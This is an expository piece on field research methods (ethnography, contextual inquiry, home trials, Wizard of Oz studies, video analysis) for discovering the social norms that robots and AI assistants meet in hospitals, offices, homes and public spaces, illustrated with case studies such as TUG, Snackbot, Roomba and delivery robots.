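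A third anthropologist, Diana Forsythe, did her fieldwork among the people building AI. From 1986 she spent years in American laboratories that made expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement using stored rules. *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) describes how the builders got those rules by interviewing an expert, often only one, and turning the answers into code. They seldom watched the expert at work. As a result, they collected what the expert could put into words but missed what the expert did without thinking and what the expert's colleagues knew. The builders' accounts of their own jobs had similar gaps. They tended to describe their work as solving problems and writing code, although Forsythe saw them spend much of the day in meetings and on correspondence.

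She later worked on a computer system to explain migraine to patients. Fieldwork for the project showed that many patients feared they had a brain tumour and often didn't tell the doctor. A designer who interviewed only doctors about what patients needed to know could easily have missed this fear.

### One robot on two wards

A study of TUG, a hospital delivery robot, gives some of the best evidence of how local these expectations can be. TUG was a box on wheels that found its own way along corridors and into lifts, and announced its arrival aloud. In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) used ethnographic data from a hospital that used the robot, and found dramatic differences between the medical units and the post-partum unit, where women recover after giving birth.

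In the post-partum unit, staff fitted the robot into their work and social life. One of them called it "my buddy", according to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the study. Forlizzi recalled in Scienceline's *Artificial (emotional) intelligence* (2013) that the maternity staff had also decorated the robot and sung to it. On the oncology ward, staff swore at the robot and some kicked it. They told researchers about the kicking, which slightly eases the concern that people hide bad behavior from observers.

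Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the contrast to the patients. Cancer patients were more likely to need something urgently, so staff often had to drop one task for another. As Boinot (2010) summarises in *A robot as a co-worker?*, the robot ran to fixed hours and needed someone to load it, for example with linen. In oncology, the person who should have loaded it might be taking a patient to the operating room, in which case the delivery couldn't go ahead. In the post-natal unit, emergencies were rarer and a member of the maintenance staff was always there to load it. The robot therefore saved work in the post-natal unit but added work in oncology. It also broke down more on the medical units, because their corridors were busy and cluttered.

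The TUG robot also interrupted people, announcing itself in the same way whether they were chatting or dealing with a crisis. One member of the nursing staff, quoted by Bakadesuyo, had shouted at it, "Can't you see I'm on the phone?" Another was insulted that she stood aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on". Both were complaining about rules that they followed themselves and expected anyone who worked there to follow. Either person could probably have stated these rules if asked, but TUG was following neither of them when it arrived on the ward.

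Forlizzi has also suggested that staff on the cancer ward were projecting the stress of their surroundings onto the robot. If so, the kicking reflects their working conditions more than their norms. Stress probably did make everything worse, but it doesn't explain why someone would complain specifically that the robot failed to make way for patients. Because the units differed in patients, workload, loading and corridors, the study can't show whether the oncology staff would have accepted a robot that waited quietly for them to get off the phone. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010) reports that Aethon, which makes TUG, was using the findings to improve the robot.

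A developer who had studied only the post-natal unit would have concluded that hospital staff like being told when a delivery arrives. Boinot concludes that designers should fit a robot to the unit rather than to the organisation, but even the unit may be too broad a category. *Robot Assisted Tower Construction* (2018) cites a British study of two pharmacy robots in which technicians expanded their role by tending the robot, while pharmacy assistants lost control of their own tasks. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) similarly warns against applying results from one hospital to another unless their workflow and resources are comparable.

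People who use the same corridor can disagree sharply, as happened at a Danish hospital that installed robots in 2016 to spare its kitchen staff from hauling heavy carts through the basement. For *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021) interviewed 26 employees, watched two robots at work and took tours guided by kitchen staff. The corridor had one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for the porters' trucks, and nobody had formally assigned the robots to either. The hospital painted robot lanes at the junctions and expected the robots to stay in them, but the robots steered around people and boxes, often drove down the middle, and stopped whenever something came too close.

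The porters got nothing from the robots except delays. Frustrated workers switched them off, locked them in rooms and poured food into them. The kitchen staff, who were supposed to benefit, couldn't tell whether a missing robot had a technical fault or a porter had interfered with it, and eight of the sixteen interviewed went back to doing some of the robots' work themselves. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup think a pilot might have exposed these problems, but the hospital didn't run one. Fieldwork before the purchase could have found the two lanes and the porters' impatience with anything slow. It would have been harder to predict what people would do to a robot that ignored both.

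### Norms that formed around Snackbot

Some norms don't exist until the machine arrives, so earlier fieldwork can't find them. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, in *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (2012), put a robot called Snackbot into a university office building for four months. It was about four and a half feet tall, with a head that moved and a mouth made of lights, and three afternoons a week it brought people snacks they had ordered online. Twenty-one employees used the service for up to two months each. The robot's camera and microphone recorded their conversations with it, and the researchers interviewed everyone at the end.

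To prepare, Lee and colleagues surveyed employees the year before and learned that people would value fresh, healthy snacks. They also watched a hot dog vendor with his regular customers and based the robot's conversations on his (recognise the customer, greet them, chat, hand over the food, say goodbye). When the participants signed up, they expected something like a delivery cart.

After a few weeks, people in the offices began to correct each other's treatment of the robot. When Snackbot asked one participant which rooms to show visitors on a tour, she replied that someone would probably program that. Her office mate told her she had made Snackbot feel bad, and on its next visit she apologised to it. Another participant complained that the robot was slow, and his office mate excused it by saying, "Hey, it's Monday." When the robot froze halfway through a delivery, people didn't know whether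 they could take their cookie, because colleagues would ask why they were stealing from Snackbot.

Some of this was obviously a joke, and people can enjoy accusing a colleague of hurting a robot's feelings without believing it has any. But the teasing still enforced a rule. One participant said that she was "a little bit meaner" to the robot until she heard a colleague say goodbye to it and wish it a good day. The recordings support her account. In her early encounters she took the snack before the robot had finished speaking and told it to go away, and later she was more polite. Participants overall also became more likely to call the robot a friend or to refer to it and themselves as "us". In Bicchieri's terms, they had learned both what others did and what others thought they ought to do.

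The observer problem is harder to dismiss here than on the ward, because the robot carried the camera. People had agreed to be recorded in return for free snacks, so they may have been polite to Snackbot partly because researchers would be watching. But the reprimands came from people standing nearby, and the recordings also show members of one lab imitating absent colleagues and their accents to entertain each other, which doesn't look like best behaviour. A human operator near the robot chose its lines from a script, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people who knew this may have reacted more warmly. They also point out that practices could have changed or disappeared in a longer study.

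The design helped to create the norm. Snackbot invited people to take their snack at a set point in the script, and it had no easy way to let them end a conversation early. If it had just held out the tray, people would not have had to wait for permission. Five of the 21 participants thought that socialising with it was pointless, and one compared it to a cash machine. All of them thought that it should know when they were too busy to chat. That expectation long predated the robot, and a few weeks of ordinary fieldwork in the offices would probably have found it, but researchers could find the rule about stealing from Snackbot only by coming back after the launch.

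### An AI assistant on a support desk

The same approach works for software without a physical body. In 2023 the software company Atlassian gave 30 of its customer support engineers a prototype assistant built on a language model. An engineer typed a question, and the assistant returned a summary of relevant documents and a draft reply to the customer. The engineer then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for accuracy. *Ethnographic Perspectives on AI Chatbots in Customer Support* (Rheams, 2024) describes the fieldwork that accompanied this trial.

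The thumbs ratings are a simple form of preference data, and on their own they were misleading. Rheams and his colleagues compared the assistant's drafts with the final text of 100 support tickets and found that less than 20% of the final text came from the AI. Engineers usually kept only a few phrases or bullet points, even when they had marked the answer as correct and helpful. They always wrote the greeting themselves and restated the customer's problem in their own words. A developer who trained a model on the ratings alone could have made its drafts more accurate without learning that engineers would discard most of the text.

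Comparing two texts was enough to find that gap, and a developer could automate the comparison without an ethnographer. But the comparison couldn't explain why the engineers discarded text they had approved. Rheams watched them work before interviewing them so that he could ask about what he had seen. They took pride in writing tickets, and most wanted the reply to be in their own voice. One engineer from Brazil used the assistant to check whether a Portuguese pun would work in English, because he wanted the customer to get some sense of his personality. He didn't think the assistant's own writing could build that kind of rapport.

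This may not be a norm, since each engineer might simply like writing, in the way that Bicchieri likes clean teeth. Rheams describes the pride as something the team shares, which suggests more than personal taste, but the test would be how engineers react when a colleague pastes in a whole AI reply and sends it. If they think less of him, an assistant that makes pasting easier is encouraging people to break a team norm.

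This was light fieldwork compared with two months on a ward. Atlassian's staff work remotely, so Rheams shadowed them over Zoom, and the recorded sessions came to about 17 hours. He said little while watching, except to encourage engineers to explain their decisions as they worked. He had worked in technical support, and he followed the engineers' chat channels and joined their team meetings, which he found invaluable.

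Both of the usual objections apply with some force. Rheams was an Atlassian employee who advised its senior leadership, and he was studying people who had reason to think that AI might take their jobs and who may have preferred to keep what they knew to themselves. The company had also assigned the teams for the trial and was logging almost every click they made in the prototype. Rheams got managers to agree that refusing to take part would not count against anyone, and kept the recordings where participants' managers couldn't see them. He also began interviews by admitting that he was worried about influencing the answers, and says that this led to some of his most surprising findings. These precautions would make it easier for participants to speak frankly about the assistant. They would do less to capture the views of an engineer who thought the whole project was a mistake, because that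 engineer could opt out. Some engineers did opt out, saying they had other projects, and Rheams recognised that this could leave him with people who already liked AI.

The prototype could answer a question once but couldn't continue the conversation, and its answers always went through an engineer before reaching the customer. An AI agent that replies to customers directly leaves no draft for anyone to rewrite. The engineers might care just as much about who speaks to the customer, but comparing texts would no longer show it. Someone would have to notice how they talk about the agent when a customer thanks them for a message it sent.

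## Contextual inquiry and trials in homes

Contextual inquiry is a short form of fieldwork designed for product teams, few of which can spend two months on a hospital ward before they build something. A researcher watches someone do a task where they usually do it and asks questions along the way. Beyer and Holtzblatt (1995) describe the method in *Apprenticing With the Customer*, after nine years of taking engineers, writers and marketing staff to watch their customers work. They think newcomers need no more than a day of training.

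### The researcher as apprentice

The training is short because newcomers learn to act as apprentices to the person doing the work, instead of learning a list of interview techniques. A master craftsman can teach without preparing lessons, by talking about the job as he does it. Beyer and Holtzblatt argue that people become aware of much of what they do only while doing it. One customer told them he never used a manual's index because the answer was "never in the index", but he couldn't say what he had looked up. When they watched him search, he used words from his own trade, while the index listed parts of the software.

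Their book chapter *Principles of Contextual Inquiry* (1997) adds four principles to the apprentice role. Context means going to where the work happens and keeping the conversation on particular events. Partnership means the researcher and worker share control, so either can stop to point something out. Interpretation means sharing the researcher's understanding of an event with the worker, who can correct it. Focus means deciding beforehand which part of the work matters, while watching for signs that the choice was too narrow.

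A visit lasts two to three hours. It starts with up to 15 minutes of ordinary introductions and an overview of the job. The researcher then takes about 30 seconds to explain some unusual rules: the worker will carry on working, the researcher will interrupt her, and she can tell him to wait.

The main part of the visit is watching and asking questions. When Beyer and Holtzblatt asked a secretary how she started her day, she said she just came in and got started. They asked her to do it. She hung up her coat, checked her chair for anything from her boss, turned on her computer, and then checked the answering machine and the fax. She then made coffee and, because it was the first of the month, read the counters on the copier and the postage meter.

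The researchers then offered the interpretation that she checked first for anything urgent, however it arrived. She corrected them, explaining that things from her boss came first because they were for her to do, while a fax or a phone message might be for anyone. If they had asked whether she had a strategy for starting the day, she would probably have said no, but the slightly wrong interpretation gave her something to correct. In about the last 15 minutes of a visit, the researcher sums up what he has learned, and the worker can correct that too.

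A nurse or a secretary might agree to a proposed rule out of politeness. Beyer and Holtzblatt think this is unlikely in the middle of a task, because a description that doesn't fit bothers people until they fix it. When one researcher called a salesman's car a travelling office, the salesman changed it to a travelling desk. Beyer and Holtzblatt also teach researchers to treat "Umm... could be" as a polite no, because people usually respond at once to an interpretation that fits.

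This is convincing for tasks, because the secretary can compare the statement with what she has just done, but it is less convincing for norms. She might believe her colleagues would disapprove if she made coffee before checking her chair, but she cannot find out from anything on her desk whether they would.

### What a short visit gains and loses

A team could use the roughly 320 working hours of a two-month stay to make about a hundred three-hour visits to different people, not counting travel time. Visiting that many people makes it much easier to tell one person's habit from a widespread one. The engineers who will build the system can also go on the visits, so they don't have to rely on someone else's report.

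The main drawback of short visits is that they usually miss rare events. Suppose someone interrupts a drug count badly once a fortnight, or once in 80 working hours. A researcher on a three-hour visit has about a 4% chance of seeing it. One visit to each of a hundred wards would reveal about four such incidents, but the researcher would never see how the same people behaved the next time.

Researchers can recover some of this by asking about the past. One customer said she had passed a report to the typists. The interviewer asked about the steps she had skipped and learned that she had read it first, that a green sticker marked it as high priority, and that she had sent a copy to the claims department. She added that she always phoned Claims when she sent them one of these reports. The call might be a courtesy that Claims expects or just her own habit. An interviewer who spends the whole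 visit with her won't see how Claims reacts when somebody doesn't phone.

Contextual inquiry can also hide the norms that an AI developer needs. The 1997 chapter advises researchers to be nosy, follow the person down the hall, and invite in any visitor who hovers at the door, unsure whether to interrupt. That is sensible advice for someone designing accounting software, but someone designing an assistant that has to know when to interrupt needs to observe the visitor's hesitation, and the invitation cuts it short.

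### Getting into a home

Families have more reason than offices to refuse a stranger who wants to follow them from room to room. Even after a family agrees, fieldwork is harder in a home than in an office. Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, point out that something relevant can happen in any room, often when the researcher isn't there. Filming everything would make the setting unnatural, and people find their routines hard to describe because they carry them out without much thought.

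Family members also differ in authority. A parent usually decides whether the researcher can come in, and may sit beside a child who is answering questions about the parent's rules.

Researchers avoid some of these problems by leaving materials in the home for people to record their own lives. The simplest is a diary. In *ELLA* (2026), parents in ten families kept one for eight days while they had a storytelling robot at home. Cultural probes are packs of small tasks, such as postcards to answer or a camera and a list of things to photograph, that prompt people to record parts of their lives a researcher might not think to ask about.

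A prototype goes further because the family has to live with it. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families hosted a robot for about a week and kept a shared spreadsheet of their plans for it, including details such as who left for school at 7:22. The researchers paid each family $50 if the robot was on and ready for some time on at least three days. Families could therefore ignore the robot without losing money, which makes their choice to use it more informative.

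Before an AI assistant exists, researchers can study how a household treats it by having a hidden person play its part. They call this a Wizard of Oz trial, after the man behind the curtain.

### Robot vacuum cleaners

Early research on robots in homes often used the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that was one of the first consumer robots to do real housework. Jodi Forlizzi studied how American families lived with it. The US National Science Foundation's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life* describes a woman who said "Excuse me" after bumping into hers, and a family that named theirs Robby.

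Fink and colleagues gave Roombas to nine households in Switzerland in 2011 and followed them for six months. They visited each household up to five times and held 44 interviews. For ten days before some of the visits, the households kept a diary of who cleaned what, with which tool, and what came before or after, such as guests arriving. The entries covered 634 cleaning tasks.

Women did 75% of the vacuuming and ran 67% of the robot's sessions. One mother explained that only she used the Roomba because it was a vacuum cleaner and her husband never vacuumed. The diaries show a clear division of labour, but they don't show what anyone else in the house would say if she stopped.

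There is better evidence of a norm about where people could see the robot. People didn't want its charging station in the living room, even though that was an obvious place for it because it needed an electrical socket and some open floor. One mother said that nobody wants a vacuum cleaner beside the table when friends come to dinner, because "It looks too much like work!" She cared about how her home would look to guests, and she expected other people to feel the same. An engineer who considered only the floor plan would have put the charging station in the living room.

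Six months was long enough for some early reactions to fade. A 71-year-old woman talked to her Roomba and felt bad about letting it work alone. She phoned the researchers before a holiday, worried that it would lack attention while she was away. After about three months she stopped using it. A two-week trial would probably have recorded her as a devoted owner. Children in several families helped the robot by feeding it crumbs, but they soon stopped. Earlier American research, by contrast, had found that the robot got the whole household involved in cleaning. Fink and colleagues saw most of the changes in the first two months, so a trial may not need to last half a year for the novelty to wear off.

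The researchers interviewed each household together and had children rate the robot in front of their parents, which the researchers acknowledge may have biased the answers. This would be a worse problem in a study of family rules, because a child may want to complain about the people in the room.

### A reminder robot and the parents' rules

Questionnaires can show which parts of family life people would let a robot into. In *Robots in Family Routines*, Xu, Cagiltay and colleagues (2024) asked 150 American parents to rate how helpful a robot would be with 48 routines, on a scale from 1 to 5. Studying for tests scored highest, at 3.47, just ahead of limiting time on fun activities such as television and phone use. Bedtime rituals such as a good-night kiss scored 1.88, and visits to relatives 1.70. The ratings don't show how a robot should behave during the routines it is allowed to join.

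In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) visited ten families at home with cards showing 20 of the routines that parents had rated most helpful. Each family picked about five and explained how those routines went. Parents and children then designed reminders with the researchers, partly by moving through the house pretending to be the robot. They specified the time, place and person for each reminder, and what had to be happening before the robot spoke. Families preferred a short window to an exact minute. They also considered how long a child should be watching television before the robot stepped in, and how many times a day it could repeat itself. Designing a schedule made the families think about how much reminding counts as nagging, which people seldom state.

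Eight of the families then lived with the robot for about four days. It drove to a chosen spot, took a photo, and used an AI model to check whether the conditions for a reminder held. It gave 77 reminders, 49 because of what it saw and 28 because someone checked its screen. One evening it found two grumpy children arguing over their homework and suggested they work in different places, which their mother thought was good advice.

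Other reminders came at the wrong moment. The robot warned a boy about screen time while he was reading a book with a friend. It used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and newer models should make fewer mistakes like that. Changes in the families' plans are harder to handle. One daughter fell ill, which disrupted her bedtime and violin practice. Another family started eating dinner on the patio, where the robot couldn't remind them about phones at the table. A robot that recognised every object in the house would still need to know whether the usual rules apply to a sick child.

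Parents in seven of the eight families liked having a neutral messenger do some of the reminding, and several thought their children took reminders better from the robot. But the robot had no authority of its own. One boy, told to go to bed, answered "shut up, robot". A child in another family said its reminders didn't motivate him because "it won't hit me... unless it tells my parents". The robot also didn't always stay neutral. When a mother who was arguing with her son about helping with dinner asked it, half joking, whether it had anything to say about family cooperation, it gave a short speech supporting her.

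Xu and colleagues suggest involving parents when a child ignores a reminder, though they warn that this could affect roles and privacy within the family. A robot that did this would also be reporting on the child. *LUDIUS* (2026), a set of tests for household robots, requires a robot never to tell a resident's secret to the person the resident is keeping it from. A child may think an extra hour on the iPad is a secret and a parent may not, and finding out that they disagree doesn't settle whose view should prevail.

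The parents probably also influenced the findings more than the children did. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that children's voices are underrepresented in their report. The families were mostly white, with above-average incomes, and several said four days was too short to judge the robot's effect.

### Nova and the people behind it

Johnson, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Innovation*, ran a longer trial of Nova, a planned AI assistant for family wellbeing. They recruited ten families with children aged six to ten and household incomes above $125,000, and nine finished. Before the trial, the parents shared a week of calendars, to-do lists and the notes on their fridges. For the next four weeks they talked to Nova in a group chat on Slack, with a one-hour session each week.

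Three researchers played Nova. When a parent sent a message, the first researcher asked ChatGPT or Gemini a question. The second edited the answer, and the third adapted it to what they knew about the family and posted it. This took about a minute, and the researchers asked families to be patient with a slow prototype.

The conversations were chaotic. In 20 minutes, one couple went from looking for a new house to planning a holiday to potty training, with each parent starting and dropping topics. Johnson and colleagues had expected to need several weeks to see relationships form, but the way topics overlapped also became a main finding. Their engineers designed a way to sort such conversations by topic, and the team filed four patent applications. The setup caused some of the confusion, because the researchers had banned threaded replies, partly to avoid overlooking requests.

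By the end of the second week, parents were joking with Nova and calling it "he" or "she". In the fourth week, scheduling conflicts forced the team to change the people playing Nova, and some participants noticed the change in style and were concerned. This is good evidence that people pay attention to an assistant's manner over time, though the manner they had got used to came partly from the people playing it.

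The trial also tested when families wanted a real person. Eight of the nine families never asked for one unprompted, but families accepted seven of Nova's nine offers. Counting only requests would have understated how much families wanted human help. The parents may have felt that asking was an imposition, or may not have thought of it. The counts don't distinguish these explanations, which call for different designs.

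A Wizard of Oz trial has a weakness for studying norms, because the hidden person already knows most of them. A researcher who saw that a reply would embarrass one parent in front of the other would probably rewrite it without much thought, so nobody would observe how the family reacted to the mistake. If the team kept both the AI's first answer and the message the researcher posted, the differences would be a useful record of norms the model had missed, much like the engineers' rewrites of AI drafts at Atlassian.

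Nova was a family assistant, but only parents took part in the trial. The trial therefore can't show what a ten-year-old would think of his parents discussing him with an AI.

### Asking people who have never had a robot

Interviews are cheaper than any of these trials and can find some of the same concerns. In *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 Americans over Zoom, for an average of 37 minutes, about a fictional household robot that they let participants believe was real. About half worried that a shared robot would leak their information to someone else in the household. One mother was uneasy about a camera near a daughter who might be getting changed. Parents in two of the reminder-robot families raised nearly the same concern, so in that case an interview was enough to find it.

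Participants found other expectations harder to imagine. One said she had no concerns about a robot and "wouldn't even know where to begin" until she had experienced one. Only a few people worried about a robot that moved around and mapped the home. In Switzerland, where people had an actual robot driving past them, some felt that its movement intruded on their privacy and didn't like running it while they were out.

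### Learning from complaints and silence

Companies that already sell smart-home devices can also learn from their customers. For *From Rights to Rites* (2026), Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues interviewed 33 designers, developers, researchers and product managers who worked on Amazon Alexa, Google Nest and Microsoft's Azure IoT. Most worked on products for India and the UK. The interviewees often learned that a device had broken a household's expectations when customers complained, stopped using it or went quiet. One said that extended silence was sometimes more informative than feedback forms.

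When people complained, the practitioners tried to tell ordinary friction from cases where a device had behaved as designed but still seemed rude or intrusive. In those cases, they adjusted its timing, its tone or how much it did without asking. One described a product that had come to feel pushy over several releases, though nothing had broken. A researcher who spent four days in a home wouldn't have seen that change.

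The other advantage is scale. An offence that happens once a year in the average home happens about 2,700 times a day across a million homes. Fieldworkers observing eight families for four days would have less than a one in ten chance of seeing it, but the company can learn about it even if only a small share of customers complain.

Silence is much harder to interpret, as the reminder-robot study shows. A developer who saw only a count of reminders might have misread several of the families:

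| What the count might suggest | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|
| A boy was spending less time on screens. | He was using his iPad upstairs, possibly to avoid the robot. |
| A family had stopped using phones at dinner. | They were eating on the patio, where the robot couldn't see them. |
| A family needed almost no reminders. | Their robot had failed to dock and lost part of the trial to a flat battery. |

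With better device logs, the researchers could have explained the battery but not the iPad, and the first family might have looked like a success. They found out what had happened by asking the people who had been there.

Complaints also come from only some of the people a device affects. The account holder can contact support, but a guest probably won't, and a child may have no way to. Vishwarupe and colleagues say they studied practitioners' accounts, not households' own experience, and they call for long-term research in homes to compare with those accounts. Some of the practitioners' companies don't rely on complaints alone, because they also do their own user research. Complaints and usage records are most useful for deciding which homes to visit and what to ask about.

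Suppose the woman in the kitchen turned off spoken messages that evening. The developer would have a record that the setting was changed and when, but the record would look the same if she had got tired of the voice. If a pop-up asked her why, she might answer "privacy", which would be true but would probably lead the developer to add a password.

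## Video analysis of robots in public places

People who meet a robot on the pavement cannot change its settings, and few will contact the company that runs it. To learn what these people expected of the robot, researchers have to study how they react on the spot. Sociologists have studied such reactions since the 1960s, at first by provoking them.

### Breaking expectations by accident

In a breaching experiment, someone behaves in a way that the people around them don't expect, and the researcher studies how those people respond. In one of the experiments that Garfinkel published in 1964, students went home and acted like lodgers. They were formal and polite, and avoided getting personal. Their families could no longer make sense of them. According to Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*, most of the families were not amused even after the students had explained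 themselves. One student's sister replied coldly, "Please, no more of these experiments. We're not rats, you know."

Lodgers are supposed to be polite, but these families were offended when a son or daughter behaved like one. Few families would list "don't be formal with us" among their rules, but these families noticed at once when someone broke it. The sister's reply also shows how easy it is to misread a reaction. She had already heard the explanation and was complaining about being experimented on, not about how a brother or sister should behave at home.

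Breaching experiments don't have to upset anyone. *Experiencing the Future Mundane* (2024) argues that they are meant to make an everyday scene strange enough for people to notice how they expect it to work, and that only some of the original experiments caused trouble. *Breaching the Future* (2019) traces their use in design to 2002, when Steve Mann used wearable computers in public performances meant to cause trouble and so expose surveillance by organisations. The paper's own experiments were gentler and only presented people with imagined autonomous systems for the home.

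A robot without social skills can break people's expectations without anyone planning it. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, treat the cleaning robots they filmed at a European airport as "breaching devices". The robots are only there to clean the floor, but they will drive between travellers and their luggage to do it. Researchers don't have to stage anything and can watch a robot do the same thing in front of hundreds of strangers. However, while Garfinkel's students knew which expectation they were breaking, researchers watching a robot have to work that out from people's reactions, and the robot may have broken several at once.

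### How the analysis works

Ethnomethodologists use video because these encounters last a few seconds and depend on details that an observer can't remember. They start by recording ordinary encounters. At the airport, two researchers collected six hours of video of two cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, in three areas. They followed the robots with handheld cameras, and for one session they put a third camera on top of the larger robot.

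Researchers then choose what to study closely. The airport team watched all the footage and picked out 40 clips in which something went wrong, went unusually smoothly, or seemed especially typical or odd. After discussing these, they selected 22 shorter clips to transcribe, each ten seconds to a minute long.

The transcript records talk, movement and gaze in the order they happen. This shows whether someone stepped back before a robot turned, because they anticipated where it was going, or a second later, in reaction.

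Finally, the researchers use each person's next action as evidence of how that person understood the last one. Suppose two people reach a narrow doorway and one slows down. If the other speeds up and walks through, she has taken the slowing as an offer to go first. If she stops too, she probably hasn't, and the first person can correct the misunderstanding, perhaps by waving her through. Because she had to interpret the slowing too, the researchers don't have to rely only on their own sense of what it means. But her response is weaker evidence of what the first person intended, and it doesn't show whether she privately thought him rude.

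This method can show what kinds of trouble occur, but it isn't designed to measure how often. Brown and colleagues chose clips that clearly showed the robots' difficulties, and they note that the robots moved without problems much of the time.

### Making way for delivery robots

*Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2023) studies the six-wheeled, knee-high robots that deliver groceries and coffee in Milton Keynes and Northampton in England. Over three days, the team followed robots with two cameras and collected about 12 hours of video. They ordered some deliveries themselves so they could film a whole journey. One researcher also spent a week observing similar robots in Tallinn to check the team's observations from England.

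Most of what Pelikan and colleagues filmed around delivery robots was much easier to miss than the attacks and rescues from snow that news stories often cover. Two people walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. A pedestrian caught between a robot and another post turned sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. A restaurant worker taking in supplies pulled his trolley inwards three times in about ten seconds as a robot approached, and waited until it had gone before putting down a traffic cone.

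Pelikan and colleagues call this accommodation work, and argue that the people on the street in effect grant the robots passage. A company could truthfully report that a robot finished its trip without a human driver, even though a dozen people had moved out of its way. The robots probably got more help than the film shows, because the researchers did not study the remote operators who monitor the fleet.

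Pedestrians generally expect you to go promptly when they make room for you, though few would think to mention it. A window cleaner's encounter with a robot provided some of the best evidence of such a norm. The cleaner saw the robot approaching, stopped work and made room for it. A pedestrian would probably have sped up at that point, but the robot seemed to slow down. The cleaner said "come on, then", followed by "hurry up", and gave it a little kick. The kick would look like abuse in a photograph, but the full sequence looks more like impatience with someone who isn't taking the way through they've been offered. Pelikan and colleagues think the first remark was possibly meant for the researcher who was filming, so the cleaner may also have been playing to the camera.

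People's accommodation of robots makes it difficult to teach robots manners from recorded behaviour alone. *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* (Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti, 2025) describes three people walking together on a wide pavement who spread into an arc around an oncoming robot. Among pedestrians, the person walking alone normally goes around the group. A model trained on film of people near robots would learn that groups make way for a robot, so it would predict people's behaviour accurately but get the norm backwards. Film of people passing each other would be better training data. A developer could collect it without ethnographers, but would first have to realise that people move differently around robots than around each other.

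### A robot in a queue

Brown and colleagues found that the robots at the airport had trouble recognizing where others were going, who was with whom, and what a place was for, all of which people usually grasp at a glance.

A clip from a café gives the clearest example of the trouble over who is with whom. A man and two women are queuing at the counter, with the man in front, when a robot turns towards them.

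| What the robot does | What the people do | How they seem to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the gap between the man and the first woman | The man steps forward and the women step back | It is coming through |
| Stops and wiggles left and right | All three stare at it | They can't tell what it will do next |
| Stays still for a second or two | The first woman moves to widen the gap | It is still coming, and needs more room |
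| Turns its steering wheel all the way right, then left, and moves towards one of them | They are amused | It isn't going to use the gap |
| Drives around the far side of the queue | The last woman moves out of its way | It is going around them, and she is in the way |

The most informative moment is when the first woman widened the gap. She could have taken the robot's stop to mean that it was waiting for her or had broken down. By making more room, she showed that she thought it still needed to get through. The three people also kept their order, since the man moved towards the counter and the women away from it.

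Brown and colleagues conclude that a robot needs to recognise a queue and avoid driving through the middle of it. That is sensible advice, but the clip is better evidence for a different norm, that a robot should use the space people make for it. The people in the queue made room straight away and were puzzled when the robot stopped and didn't use it. The window cleaner had the same complaint. Film of a human cleaner with a mop arriving at the same counter would help show whether people mind a cleaner crossing a queue at all. If human cleaners go around or wait for a quieter moment, that would be much stronger evidence for the rule about queues.

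The worst problem caused by a robot failing to account for what a place is used for happened outside the toilets, where people stood with their luggage waiting for companions. A robot went back and forth about a metre from the doors, drove between a couple and their bags so that they had to snatch the bags away, and then stopped in front of the entrance. Any traveller could see that the bags belonged to the couple and that people needed to use the door. At one of the gates, a robot started cleaning when the floor was empty, but a few minutes later it was stuck among passengers coming off a plane, and a supervisor had to drive it away manually. To avoid this, the robot would have needed the flight times as well as a map of the airport.

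Brown and colleagues say these robots may not be particularly advanced, and that it would be unfair to judge them on social skills they weren't built to have. A current vision model could probably recognise a queue from a single photograph. Knowing when to move is harder, because people adjust to each other continuously and an offer of space may last only a second. The robots mostly avoided collisions, the delays were short, and the staff involved considered the robots a success. But Brown and colleagues say that small frustrations add up, and that the cleaners did a lot of work to supervise the robots and keep them out of trouble.

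### The halting problem

In another clip, a robot again had trouble judging where people were going. It stopped directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child, who all had to stop too. After a few seconds the pedestrians began to walk around it, but the robot set off again into the path of the mother and child, and she had to pull the child along to get past in time. The pedestrians had no way to tell whether the robot had stopped to let them go first or for some other reason.

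Brown and other colleagues had already named this the halting problem, borrowing the name of an unrelated problem in computer science, in a study of self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes how they analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, filmed by enthusiasts riding in the cars. In one video, a family of four is standing at the kerb of a residential street. A driverless car slows down, and the parents wave it on. It stops beside them anyway for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car starts moving too, and they jump back onto the pavement. The passenger winds down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

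The family behaved reasonably throughout. They offered to let the car go first, but it stopped, which looked like a refusal. After 11 seconds, they took the stop as a signal to cross. A human driver who had stopped for that long would have expected them to cross, or would have waved if there had been a misunderstanding.

When an unsure system stops, which software designers may think of as the neutral choice, other people have to interpret the stop, and the wrong person may respond to it. Barry Brown wrote in The Conversation's *Driverless cars* that the cars his team recorded most often responded to unusual situations by halting. Reeves and colleagues filmed a delivery robot that braked at the entrance to a shopping centre just after one pedestrian had crossed in front of it. A second pedestrian, who had been waiting, took this as an invitation to go, but the robot started up again and drove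 towards them.

Brown suggests that cars could make it clearer what they are about to do through five elements of movement: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. For example, a car that slows early and stops well back from a crossing appears to be giving way, while one that rolls to a halt beside a pedestrian is ambiguous. His team included people who had worked on self-driving cars at Nissan, so they knew what engineers could use.

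The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's robotaxis, long known for their caution, had become more assertive in San Francisco. A driver behind two of them in a tunnel saw both change lanes at the same time, and said, "I had never seen anyone switch lanes in that tunnel". She may never have thought about the fact that people stay in their lane there until she saw two cars change lanes. Making a car more assertive can reduce its hesitation but also lead it to violate other expectations.

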